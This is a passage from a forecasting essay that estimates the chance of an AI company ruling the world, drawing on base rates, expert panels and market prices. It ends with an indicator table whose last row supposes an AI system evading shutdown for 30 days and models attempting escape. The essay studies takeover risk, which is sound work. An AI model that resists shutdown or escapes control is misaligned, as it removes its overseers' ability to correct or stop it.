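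Carlsmith's percentages can't simply replace the ones for company rule. He counted cases where many AI systems together disempower humanity without any single ruler, and he left out cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people. His reply to Soares is more useful here because it says that if one underlying factor drives several premises, a good argument makes that factor a separate premise.

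The obvious factor for company rule is an intelligence explosion that only the leader gets. Suppose a company has built AGI first, and the chance of such an explosion is 20%. If it happens, the lead has a 50% chance of becoming decisive, and a company with a decisive lead has a 50% chance of not being stopped. If it doesn't happen, those chances are 1% and 5%.

The chance that a company gains a decisive lead and goes unstopped is 5%. A forecaster who averages each chance over both cases gets 10.8% for a decisive lead and 14% for going unstopped, and multiplying these gives only 1.5%. This is too low because nearly all the decisive leads come from explosions, which also leave governments the least time to respond. The forecaster should therefore first assume that a company has a decisive lead, and then estimate whether anyone could stop it.

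### What history suggests

Nobody has ever ruled the world. A simple way to turn an empty record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

probability = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The period from 2027 to 2040 is 14 years long. The past 500 years contain about 36 periods of that length, all without a world ruler, which gives a probability of 1 in 38, or 2.6%. The past 5,000 years contain about 357, which gives 0.3%. The shorter record is a better guide, since no ruler before about 1500 could have sent orders to most of the world. Both figures cover rule by anyone, so the probability for a company must be smaller.

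Companies have ruled countries, though rarely. Besides the English East India Company, the Dutch East India Company governed much of Java, and the British South Africa Company governed what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. Each had a charter from its home state, none ruled that state, and governments eventually took over from all of them. But the takeovers often came only after decades of company rule, so a bet requiring only one year of rule would have paid out long before.

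This history is a reason to start with a low probability, and a believer needs evidence to raise it. But the believer's main argument is that AGI would change what a small group can do, and the sceptic can't answer that by citing the history again, because none of the past cases involved AGI.

### What experts expect companies to be worth

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, forecast the value of AI companies in its fourth wave, in November and December 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the top AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040, which is growth of about 5% a year. A company about to outgrow the world economy would be worth far more per employee, unless it also hired a large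 part of the world's workforce.

The experts gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each have reported a valuation of $10 billion, which is at least $2 billion per employee. In their view, then, an ordinary economy could include tiny companies with enormous value.

The panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A range based on the panel's valuations should therefore have a higher upper end.

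Economists are even more doubtful that AI will transform the economy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 leading economists gave an average chance of 14% that the world of 2030 would best match a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for American growth was 3.5% a year. Output would then double in 20 years, but Tom Davidson's argument that a leader could outgrow everyone else requires it to double in about two years. The economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy. They may be right, but they too are extrapolating from a world without AGI.

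### What interest rates and share prices imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, which makes market prices a useful check on experts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would then have to offer savers more. In a standard simplified model,

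real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance that money stops mattering + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10%, it would be 11%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 10% chance of extinction every year, it would be 13%.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Carlsmith has cited market evidence as one reason he became somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate.

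A later paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), measured how yields on US government bonds moved around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. In the paper's model, a typical release either lowered the growth that investors expected or cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.13 percentage points. Investors evidently took AI seriously, but the releases made them expect less upheaval. Fifteen dates is a small sample, and other news may have moved yields at the same time.

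The theory is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI will bring new goods worth waiting for, such as much longer lives, people might save more now and rates could fall. Wealth might also buy influence over what AI does. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that accept lower returns on productive investment because being rich will matter more later. Interest rates still rise in that model, but they diverge from the returns on capital, so an investor who watches only one could misread the other.

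Share prices look like a more direct test because they differ by company. FutureSearch reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Suppose a company that ruled the world would own half of the world's physical capital, or $200 trillion by Davidson's figure. If shareholders expected to receive all of that in such a case, and assigned no value to ordinary profits, the $852 billion valuation would imply about a 0.4% chance that OpenAI will rule the world. Ordinary profits must account for much of the price, so the implied chance is lower.

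But shareholders probably wouldn't collect, because they rely on courts to enforce their claims, and a company that no court could overrule wouldn't need to honour them. If the AI itself took over, or the government seized the company, the shares might be worth nothing. An investor who was certain that OpenAI would rule the world might therefore pay no more for its shares than someone who had never considered the possibility.

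Bonds have a similar problem. Andrews and Farboodi show that extinction and unlimited abundance have the same effect on bond prices, because money is useless after either. Company rule could resemble either or neither, depending on how the company treated everyone else. Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, which counts against the economic route to rule, but they are weak evidence about a sudden seizure of power.

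The nearest direct forecast remains the Metaculus crowd's 6% for economic dominance by a single company, since RAND's percentages aren't probabilities.

### What should change the estimate

A forecaster should decide in advance which observations would change the probability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, and looked for questions whose answers would change their estimates. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, mattered little to either group. The sceptics would have changed their estimates most in response to the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

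The thresholds below are judgements, but writing them down makes it harder to explain the evidence away later. Each observation should change a particular input. For example, if the leader's margin over its nearest rival doubled to a year, the sceptic might raise the chance of a decisive lead from 0.03 to 0.15, which would multiply the final answer by five. Interest rates aren't in the table because they could rise for too many other reasons.

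| What to watch | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best internal models of the top two companies, measured by one evaluator | Over 12 months in two tests in a row | Under 3 months when AI already does most of the research at both |
| Largest developer's share of the world's AI compute | Over 40% | Under 20% at the start of 2028 |
| Gap between the best closed and open-weight models on private tests | Over 18 months | Under 3 months |
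| Time that automated factories take to double their own capacity | Under 6 months, at one company only | Still over 2 years, five years after AGI |
| The leading company's response to its own government | Openly defies a final court order for 90 days | Obeys an order to stop training its best model |
| Who controls the leading company | Its founders gain the power to overrule its board on every decision | The US government takes it over |
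| AI outside its developer's control | One system keeps running for 30 days while people try to shut it down | Evaluators with full access find no attempt to escape in three generations of models |
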